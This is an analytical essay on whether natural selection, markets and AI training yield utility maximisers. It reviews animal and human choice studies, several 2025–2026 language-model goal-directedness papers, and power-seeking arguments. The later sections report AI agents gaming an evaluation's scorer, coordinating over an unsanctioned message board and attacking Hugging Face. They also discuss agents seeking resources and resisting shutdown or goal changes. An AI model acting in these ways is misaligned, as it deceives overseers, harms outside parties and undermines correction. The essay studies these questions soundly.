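Some animals pass the tests. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no violation of transitivity when mice chose between rewards that differed in volume or in probability. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* compared flies' preferences among mates of different genetic types with 100,000 preference networks whose directions had been randomised, and found that the flies' preferences were consistent.

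The mice had an easier task than the jays. When options differ only in volume, an animal that always takes the larger drink makes transitive choices, even if it only compares the two drinks in front of it. The jays had to weigh food against danger, and with that kind of trade-off, a rule for comparing two options can produce choices that can't be explained by assigning each option a value on a single scale.

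Choices may also be more consistent when the stakes are higher. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently among foods when hungry, and that one monkey's choices when sated contained several loops. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that harmful inconsistencies are less likely to survive. But a sated monkey may not care much which food it gets. If it tossed a coin for each pair of three foods, its choices would form a loop a quarter of the time. Hunger also doesn't guarantee consistency. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the decoy effect in slime moulds that the researchers had starved.

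### The same gamble with two different results

So far, the problem has been finding the right outcomes for a utility function. In 1996, the economist Arthur Robson identified a deeper one. Selection favours types that multiply faster, and how fast a type multiplies can depend on more than the odds and payoffs each individual faces.

Suppose an organism lives for a year, breeds once and dies. A safe type leaves 2.1 offspring. A risky type leaves either 1 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. If the risky individuals' outcomes are independent, about half of a large population leaves 1 offspring each and the other half leaves 4, so the population grows by a factor of 2.5 every year. After 20 years, there are about 91 million descendants per risky founder, compared with 2.8 million per safe founder.

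Now suppose the weather affects all risky individuals alike, so that each has 1 offspring in a bad year and 4 in a good one. A good year and a bad year together multiply the risky population by 4, equivalent to doubling every year. After ten good years and ten bad ones, a risky founder has about one million descendants, fewer than a safe founder has. Selection may be slow, since the risky type has about a 41% chance of being ahead after 20 years, 24% after 100 and 1% after 1,000.

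Every risky individual faces the same lottery in both cases, an even chance of 1 or 4 offspring. Let U be a utility function over an individual's own offspring. When luck is independent, selection favours individuals that act as if

½U(1) + ½U(4) > U(2.1),

and when luck is shared, it favours individuals that act as if the opposite were true. No U can satisfy both.

An observer could keep the model by counting "4 offspring while everyone else has 4" as a different outcome from "4 offspring while the others vary", which is a form of fine individuation. The distinction would have a biological justification, but the observer would have to know about the weather to draw it. Alternatively, she could say that the individuals distort probabilities. If utility is the number of offspring, an individual that values the gamble at 2 offspring must give the bad year a weight of two thirds, although its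 probability is one half. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* argues for a distortion in this direction.

Choosing at random can even be best when the same luck affects everyone. Suppose animals nest either in a valley or on a hill. In 70% of years the sun kills every nest on the hill, and in the other 30% a flood kills every nest in the valley. Surviving nests produce three offspring. A type that always picks the valley, which is each individual's best bet, dies out in the first flood. The type that grows fastest in the long run is one whose members each pick the valley with probability 0.7. It multiplies by 2.1 in sunny years and by 0.9 in flood years, typically growing about 63% a year.

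*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* lists this behaviour, called probability matching, among the best-known anomalies in human choice. An individual maximising a utility function over its own offspring would always choose the valley. Other utilities could at best make the two places equally good, which would give no reason to expect a 70:30 split.

Biologists also disagree about whether selection maximises fitness. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that the idea has a poor reputation in population genetics, although many biologists in other areas treat organisms as if they were trying to maximise fitness. Robson's example does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, because it follows from counting descendants.

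### How well expected utility predicts people

The usual answers to the Allais gambles show that people sometimes violate expected utility theory, but not how much predictive power the theory loses as a result. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a measure for this, which they call completeness:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

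The lowest achievable error isn't zero, because people give different answers to the same question. Suppose a naive rule has an error of 100, the best possible prediction has an error of 60, and a theory has an error of 70. The theory achieves 30 of the 40 possible points of improvement, so it is 75% complete, although its error is only 30% lower than the naive rule's.

They applied the measure to the sums of money that people considered as good as various gambles. The naive rule, which scores zero by definition, was that people value a gamble at its average payout. This rule is itself an expected-utility model, with utility proportional to money. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and give probabilities distorted weights, was about 95% complete. Expected utility with a curved utility function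 can improve on the naive rule. But for gambles that involve only gains, expected utility is the special case of prospect theory without distorted weights, so it can't fit the same data better than prospect theory does.

The weights allow prospect theory to fit the Allais answers. One of Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves converts 90% to about 71%, 10% to 19% and 9% to 18%. With these weights, anyone who values $5 million at between about 1.05 and 1.4 times as much as $1 million will give both of the usual answers.

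Fudenberg, Liang and Wayne Gao later measured this flexibility by fitting economic models to made-up data, and found that some models with few parameters were very flexible. High completeness is therefore more impressive in a theory that would have fitted badly if people had behaved differently.

In a much larger experiment, published in *Science* in 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict the choices, each constrained to the structure of a particular theory but otherwise free to fit the data. One network could learn any utility curve, another could also learn any way of weighting probabilities, and a third could let the value of a gamble depend on the gamble beside it. The less restricted networks predicted better once they had enough data, and letting a gamble's value depend on the other gamble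 greatly improved the predictions. So economists' choice of utility curve doesn't fully explain why expected utility failed. People, like slime moulds, seem to judge an option partly by comparing it with the alternatives.

Some of this comparison may be sensible. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* argues that changes of preference caused by a third option can maximise expected value even when the options won't disappear, unlike in McNamara and colleagues' model. A person who can only estimate what each gamble is worth may learn more about their values from how they compare.

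Other departures from expected-utility maximisation may be mistakes. In 2024, the economist Ryan Oprea offered people sums of money that carried no risk but were split up to look like gambles. For example, a person might see 100 boxes, ten of which contained $25 and the rest nothing, and receive the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. People misjudged these sums in much the same way as real gambles. This suggests that some apparent attitudes to risk are errors in a difficult calculation, which people might correct with practice or a calculator. Critics who reanalysed his data replied that many participants had misunderstood the instructions.

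Prospect theory and trained neural networks predict people's choices between laboratory gambles better than expected utility does. But expected utility has fewer parameters, and it may predict well enough when one option is clearly better or when people have strong reasons to calculate.

### Firms and traders that survive

Markets also select firms, through bankruptcy. In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can make firms look like maximisers even if their owners choose blindly. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the remaining travellers will be, even though none of them knew. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms whose behaviour is far from maximising returns tend to lose money and close, so economists can treat the rest as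 if they maximised returns.

In Alchian's example, the maximising model also correctly predicts the population after selection has had time to work, but it doesn't predict what any individual traveller will do. Suppose the petrol stations move to another road overnight. An economist who thinks the survivors were looking for petrol will expect them to change roads, but they will stay on the old road and run out. If thousands of new travellers then set out, the traffic will end up on the new road.

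A market can even be efficient with hardly any selection. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a market in which every trader was a program that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The market still achieved almost all the possible gains from trade. Most of this efficiency came from the market's rules, so an efficient result is weak evidence about how the traders choose.

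Lawrence Blume and David Easley asked when markets favour traders with accurate beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two traders start with equal wealth. One believes the chance of heads is 60%, and the other believes it is 50%. On each toss, both divide all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs, then split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side. Each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the accurate trader has about 7.5 times as much as the other, or 88% of the total.

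But if the accurate trader also spends 5% of her wealth before each toss, while the other spends 2%, she has only about 25% of the total after the same 100 tosses, and her share will tend to keep shrinking. Blume and Easley proved that accuracy determines who survives when traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, provided that they all dread having nothing to spend. When some bets aren't available, traders with wrong beliefs can drive out accurate ones, for example because excessive optimism about an investment leads them to save more.

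All the traders in this result maximise expected utility, so the market selects between different beliefs and rates of saving. It can also eliminate a coherent trader. A trader who wants only to maximise her expected wealth, and can bet on the coin at even odds, should stake everything on heads every time, because each bet raises her expected wealth by 20%. Her chance of having any money left after ten tosses is 0.6%. A trader who stakes a fifth of her money each time typically grows about 2% richer per toss. Gains and losses multiply, as they do for Robson's risky type under shared luck, so one total loss is permanent.

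Real firms can also survive for years with large, avoidable losses. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants free advice on basic management, such as recording defects and tracking stock. They reported in 2013 that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The owners had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they hadn't heard of them or didn't believe they would pay.

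## Whether training produces utility maximisers: evidence from AI systems

Language models are easier to test than jays or textile plants. An experimenter can ask a model the same question thousands of times, without hunger or memory of earlier answers affecting the results, and can record its internal activity while it chooses. Five groups of researchers published such tests in 2025 and 2026. The models they tested date from 2023 to 2025 and are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so how the results changed with capability matters as well as the results themselves.

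### Utilities fitted to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and made them choose one from each. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers generally asked each question ten times, and also asked it with the options swapped, because some models favour whichever comes first.

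They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, so that the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. For example, if a horse has an average utility of 0.8, a kayak has 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.18, the formula gives Φ(0.6/0.6) = Φ(1), so the model should choose the horse about 84% of the time.

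Unlike Shah's construction, a fit of this kind can fail. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the utility function has to account for all of them with 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues also tested the function on choices they had not used to fit it. Its predictions became steadily more accurate as models grew, and the share of three-outcome sets in which a model's preferences formed a loop fell below 1% for the largest models. If a model had answered at random, the function would have predicted about half of the choices, and a quarter of the sets would have formed loops.

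So a single ranking describes the larger models' answers well, but a rule much simpler than pursuing goals could produce such a ranking. Suppose a model rates each outcome by how favourably people write about it, and picks the one with the higher rating. Its choices will be transitive because the ratings put the outcomes in order. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. We would expect this similarity if the ratings came from the text, although it doesn't rule out that the models also act on them.

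Gambles are a more direct test of expected utility. If receiving $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and receiving nothing has 0, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0.5. The fitting method doesn't force this, because it estimates the gamble's utility separately, from how often the model picks the gamble over other options. The gap between the gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable. The same happened when the question left out the probabilities and the model had to judge, for example, how likely each candidate was to win an election. This shows that expected utility is a better approximation for more capable models, but a theory with distorted probabilities, such as prospect theory, might still predict their choices better, as it does for people.

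Another experiment tested whether models value things as means to an end. It used 20 simple situations, each with two possible starting points, two possible endings, and stated probabilities of each starting point leading to each ending. In larger models, the utilities of the starting points were closer to those implied by the probabilities and the utilities of the endings. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. That control makes the result harder to dismiss as chance. But a model that had only learned to rate both hard work and promotion as good would produce the same pattern.

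The test closest to ordinary behaviour used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. If there were five possible answers, choosing at random would score 20%. The score doesn't measure how far the other answers fell short of the highest utility, so a model that often picked a close second would score no better than one that picked the worst option equally often.

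### What happens when "no preference" is an option

A utility function is less useful if it describes a model's answers to only one form of question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys, either reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of a phrase. A model with stable opinions would have given the same answers each time, but all five models' answers changed significantly. The average shift was often larger than the typical difference between countries in the human survey data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

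They found similar effects in a hiring exercise, in which models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example in how much they stressed the individual or the group. The exercise covered six such contrasts, with 100 pairs of letters for each. Asking a model to explain itself before giving a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six. So did telling it that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. But the ratings for one contrast, attitudes to hierarchy, hardly changed under most of these variations.

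Khan and colleagues also re-examined a well-known result from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries got the same score.

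Mazeika and colleagues had checked for sensitivity to wording themselves. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long passages of computer code. But every version still forced a choice between two options. A high correlation across 500 outcomes is also easier to get when some are as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid. A ranking can be stable overall while the order of outcomes close together, such as lives in two countries, depends on how the question is asked.

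The two groups have different interpretations of a model's refusal to choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled A. When the sum was $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it took the car in both orders. They conclude that a model that has to answer expresses indifference by always picking A. Treating such answers as a 50:50 split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports this conclusion. Khan and colleagues think the forced answers are largely a product of the question.

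Neither result shows whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. Adding a small bonus would help distinguish the two. If the model still picks A in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500, a gap describes it better than a single price does. To run the same test on lives, someone could keep the neutral answer available and compare ten lives in one country with eleven in another. A model that values all lives equally should prefer to save the eleven, while one that declines to compare nationalities should stay neutral.

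The better format depends on what we want to predict. GPT-4o's answers on the five-point scale are a better guide to what it will say if a user asks whether some lives are worth more. The forced answers might be a better guide to how a system will rank patients when it can't leave any tied, but only if the order stays the same when the system is given patients' records instead of survey questions, which neither study tested.

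### Using the ability a model has

Language models increasingly work as agents, taking a series of actions to complete a task. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has, and only the second kind of failure counts against its pursuing the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Rohin Shah was one of the co-authors. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

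GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model has to measure it with an instrument whose typical error is a tenth of the block's height. The model can take any number of measurements. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is typically off by about 0.2 cm.

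Suppose two blocks chosen at random from a set of four make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 17 cm. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate heights, and record its errors. If they calculate that a model with those errors should be able to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model whose larger errors limited it to an average of 16.2 cm would score 1 if it reached that average.

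Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Some tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Others required it to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The score for each task measured how fully a model applied its abilities to the goal, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Most models scored between the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1 across the tasks, although they seemed to fall slightly short on those that involved measuring.

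The models usually failed by taking too few measurements. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that it reflects a general tendency. The score also differed from the model's overall performance.

One could still describe such a model as a perfect maximiser by adding a penalty for each measurement to its utility function. This is more than a redescription only if the same penalty also predicts the model's other choices. If a model behaves as though each measurement carries a penalty equal to 0.1 cm of tower height, it should measure more when the difference between blocks is worth more. It should also measure about as often when estimating heights is its only task, if accuracy is worth as much there. An observer who needs a new penalty for each task has learned little from the utility function.

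The tests also leave out models that reason at length before acting, an important gap because later agents depend heavily on such reasoning. Everitt and colleagues tried some of these models but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because the models often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

### A useless key in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a single reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. The model saw a text map of a square grid and moved one step at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 cells across and from completely open to maze-like. On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest.

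The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes makes the problem harder, so a planner should do equally well, while a model that relied on a habit such as moving right and then down would do worse. They found no significant difference on any measure, which is good evidence that the model uses the position of the goal.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. A wrong move unrelated to the key would do so only about half the time. In another layout, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if neither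 the key nor a bias towards one route affected its choice.

This resembles the cue test for habits triggered by context. The key doesn't help the model reach the goal, and the instructions explain what it does, so a model that pursued only the goal would ignore it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The effect is small when taking the key would mean a suboptimal move. Even with the useless key present, 97% of the model's moves were optimal and it reached the goal in 99% of runs. Assuming that the model pursues the goal therefore predicts nearly every move, while assuming that it has a habit of taking keys predicts many of the exceptions.

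Mistakes can also come from false beliefs. The researchers looked for these by training a small neural network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions identified only about 70% of cells correctly, but they usually put the model and the goal within about two cells of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. These moves may have been sensible given a slightly wrong estimate of where the goal was.

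That figure calls for some caution, because a move that is wrong on the real map can be right on an imprecise reconstruction by chance. Overall, the real map predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did. The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Altering single layers at the positions used for reconstruction had no effect, but altering every layer at certain other positions changed the behaviour. They therefore showed that the model contains information about the goal, but did not establish that it uses the particular map they decoded to choose its moves.

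### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask what kind of failures to expect from more capable models. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ across repeated attempts at the same task. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

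Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and four models each answer it four times.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 100, 112, 100, 112 | 106 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 50% |
| D | 98, 106, 98, 106 | 102 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

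A and B are equally inaccurate, but A always makes the same mistake and B makes different ones. D has less bias and less variance than C, but variance makes up a larger share of its error. That share can therefore rise even as a model becomes less erratic, if its inconsistent errors shrink more slowly than its consistent ones.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

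The clearest finding is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so this might only have shown that models are less consistent when a question is hard. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. If length mattered only as a sign of difficulty, that share should have been the same in both groups.

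The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, a smaller share of the larger models' errors were inconsistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to follow it steadily over many steps.

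These results count against the simple view that greater capability automatically makes a system's failures more like the steady pursuit of some goal. A system that pursues an outcome should correct itself when it drifts off course, so it can take different routes but should end in similar places. Hägele and colleagues measured the models' final results, such as which software tests their code passed, and found that these varied more after longer attempts.

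But their measure doesn't test whether choices fit a utility function. A student who wants as many marks as possible, and guesses when she doesn't know the answer, makes inconsistent errors while maximising her expected score. Consistent errors don't show that a system has a goal either, since a calculator with a faulty chip makes the same error every time. The measure also looks only at errors, so it can't be applied to a system that pursues its goal perfectly. And because which questions count as hard changes as models improve, a result about today's hardest questions may not apply to the same questions later.

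The researchers also note that their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training objectives were meaningfully wrong for those tasks. Where the training objective differs from what developers intended, they expect consistent error to dominate as models become more capable. Many worries about misaligned AI concern this case. So their prediction that advanced AI will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal depends on how well developers specify the training objective.

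Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. If model D's answer were the average of four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 16 to 4 and its share of inconsistent error from 80% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, using up to 32 attempts. They note that an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again. But many agents working on the same problem might reduce variance in a similar way if they can compare results and keep what works.

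### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI-safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat, then worked together for days to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheats.

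Not every agent took part in the attack. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board. Levine notes that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of attacking the site, and that this goal came from another AI agent, not a human. A copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong describes an agent that decided not to take part after judging that another agent's activity was malicious.

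An observer can easily fit a goal to this behaviour after the incident, but beforehand could have assumed any of several goals, which lead to different predictions.

| Assumed goal | What an observer would predict |
|---|---|
| Do the task as its designers intended | The agents work on the task and report failure if they can't do it |
| Obtain the right answers by any means | The agents look for the answers and stop once they have them |
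| Get the scorer to accept a result | The agents study the scorer and keep trying until it accepts something |

The investigators' account fits the last row best. An observer who knew that training rewarded whatever an automatic scorer accepted could have given the goal in that row serious weight in advance. She would then have expected the agents to try to cheat, and to keep trying when their first attempts failed. To predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate, or that they would attack another company, she would also have needed to know what the agents could do, whether they could communicate, and how readily one agent would adopt a goal that another proposed.

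The incident surprised at least one of the investigators, who wrote Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called it "absolutely wild". A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is plausible, but the reader offered it after the event. If the agents had instead worked quietly on their own, it would have been just as easy to say that they were trying very hard to complete the task and avoid mistakes.

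The agents' persistence is better evidence. They worked towards the same result for days and tried different means when one failed, which is hard to explain as a single fixed habit. A combination of habit and imitation might still explain some of it, if training had strengthened a tendency to probe scorers and each agent tended to follow the messages it read. A sealed simulation could separate these explanations. If the scorer began to accept honest partial results, agents that wanted its approval should lose interest in cheating. If the experimenter removed the messages that proposed cheating, imitators should stop, while agents with their own reasons to cheat should think of it again.

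The incident shows that agents can pursue an unintended result over a long period and in coordination. Hägele and colleagues had expected this to be less likely than erratic failure. Their claim is about how often each kind of failure occurs, so one incident can't test it, especially one that people heard about because it was so unusual. A test would have to count the agents' ordinary failures as well.

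### Consistent answers, persistence and one utility function

These studies concern three separate claims, though people often take them together as evidence that AI systems are becoming utility maximisers. The claims are that a model gives consistent answers about what it prefers, that it persists in a task, and that a single utility function describes its behaviour across contexts. Either of the first two can be true of a system without the other, and neither implies the third.

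A program could rank 500 outcomes without any cycles in its preferences and never act to bring one about. A chess program pursues checkmate despite obstacles but has no preferences about anything outside chess. A language model could rank outcomes consistently and pursue goals persistently, yet still have no single set of priorities, if it adopted a new goal with each set of instructions and dropped it when the task ended.

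The experiments on utilities contain some evidence of this last kind. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer their questions in the roles of American politicians and fitted a utility function to each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The same network can thus produce very different and orderly rankings, depending on a sentence at the start of the prompt. The model might still have stable priorities of its own, just as an actor can answer as somebody else without changing what she wants. In that case it should return to the same priorities whenever it isn't playing a role, but even the small changes of role in the hiring exercise affected the models' ratings.

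One could also say that the model has one goal, to do what the prompt asks, and that only the prompt varies. This description is useful if it predicts how the model behaves under new instructions, and the block and maze experiments suggest that it often would. But it doesn't predict what the model will do when the instructions don't specify what to do, or when two tasks compete for the same resources. The claim that the model has a single utility function makes a further prediction about those cases.

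Suppose a company uses one model to book travel and to manage software projects, and tells it in both cases to save staff time without wasting money. When booking travel, the model refuses to pay $30 to save an employee an hour. When managing projects, it pays $150 to save the same employee an hour. It could save more time with the same money by spending less on projects and more on travel. The model may do each job persistently and give consistent answers within each, but no single price for an hour fits both. An experimenter could measure these prices in several kinds of work, check whether they agree, and see whether they predict the model's choices in a job it hasn't done before.

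## Whether convergent instrumental subgoals follow

Even if one utility function predicted a model's choices in every job tested, it would take a further argument to conclude that the model will try to stay in operation and gain resources. Omohundro gave one in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another in 2012, both starting from the observation that some means serve almost any end. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off. The same is true of a robot whose goal is to make paperclips. That robot also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if they did. Bostrom listed five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

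### Useful to have, and worth pursuing

Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental subgoals, because attaining them would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that some of these subgoals are plausibly useful in this way, but denies that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He notes that a billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to earn it, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail.

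Machines have to make the same comparison. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and would just delay the milk by first improving itself or hoarding resources. Suppose the trip takes 20 minutes, and the agent could spend two hours building a cart that saves 5 minutes per trip. It would take 24 trips to recover the time spent building the cart, so the agent should build it if it has a thousand deliveries to make, but not if it has only one.

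Some people have told Gallow that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent system. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about some drawbacks, such as taking other people's property, which is a drawback only if the agent dislikes doing it. But time and energy spent gathering resources can't be spent on the task itself, which is a drawback under most goals, and a more capable system should need less of both.

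Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it matters how far agents would go to get power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, and very few want permanent control of the world. They hold back partly because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

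### Imagining the goal as one's own

Fernandez reaches the same subgoals through prediction. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he says that when we know a maximiser's utility function better than its behaviour, we can often predict it best by imagining what we would do in its place with the same goal. He applies this to a deliberately strange goal, the utility function that the twitching robot maximises, written as an extremely detailed description of a world without mentioning the twitches that bring it about. Somebody who wanted that exact world would have to work out how to get it, and Fernandez thinks she would want more computing power, an accurate model of her surroundings, and some assurance that nobody would turn her off too early.

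The conclusion depends on what period the description covers. If it covers only the state of the world in a hundred years, she can use a large computer in the meantime and remove every trace of it later. If it covers the whole history of consequences, then in the world it describes the robot twitched and nobody assembled a large computer on its behalf, so she would fail as soon as she began to assemble one.

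Putting ourselves in the system's place can also mislead us about what it knows or can do. For example, we know that a computer can be unplugged, but a chess program may not.

### When extra resources raise utility

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares gave the argument a mathematical form in 2015. As Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, they assume a world divided into regions, with particular rules for how the resources an agent uses at one step produce new resources at the next. Their key premise is that extra resources would let the agent follow a strategy with strictly higher utility than any it could follow without them, so every optimal strategy uses those resources. In their main example, an agent that doesn't care what happens in one region uses up that region's resources to get more of what it wants elsewhere, even if people live there.

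For example, suppose a machine has 10 units of energy and can turn each into one paperclip. People in the next valley have another 5 units, which the machine could take by using up one of its own. It can make 10 paperclips if it leaves their energy alone and 14 if it takes it, so a machine that values only paperclips takes it. Now suppose the machine also values each unit left in the valley as much as v paperclips. Leaving the energy is then worth 10 + 5v, which is more than 14 when v is above 0.8, so above that value the machine leaves it.

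The theorem therefore applies to agents whose goals satisfy its premise, but it doesn't establish how many goals do. The twitching robot's trivial utility function doesn't satisfy it, because the robot already scores the maximum and more energy couldn't raise its score.

### Counting the goals that favour keeping options open

In 2021, Alex Turner, Rohin Shah and three co-authors accepted that some reward functions make shutting down optimal, and asked what is true of most reward functions.

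Suppose one of an agent's actions leads to a single end state, X, and another leads to a choice between two, Y and Z. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the three utilities independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best. The second action is optimal whenever Y or Z is best, which happens two times in three. If the second action led to a choice of nine end states, it would be optimal nine times in ten.

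Turner and his co-authors measure the power of a state s by

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s if it acts optimally, and E averages over the reward functions we think possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The formula subtracts R(s) because power should reflect only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent stays for ever in whichever end state it reaches, and we draw rewards evenly between 0 and 1, being in X has a power of 1/2. Standing at the junction before Y and Z has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such draws.

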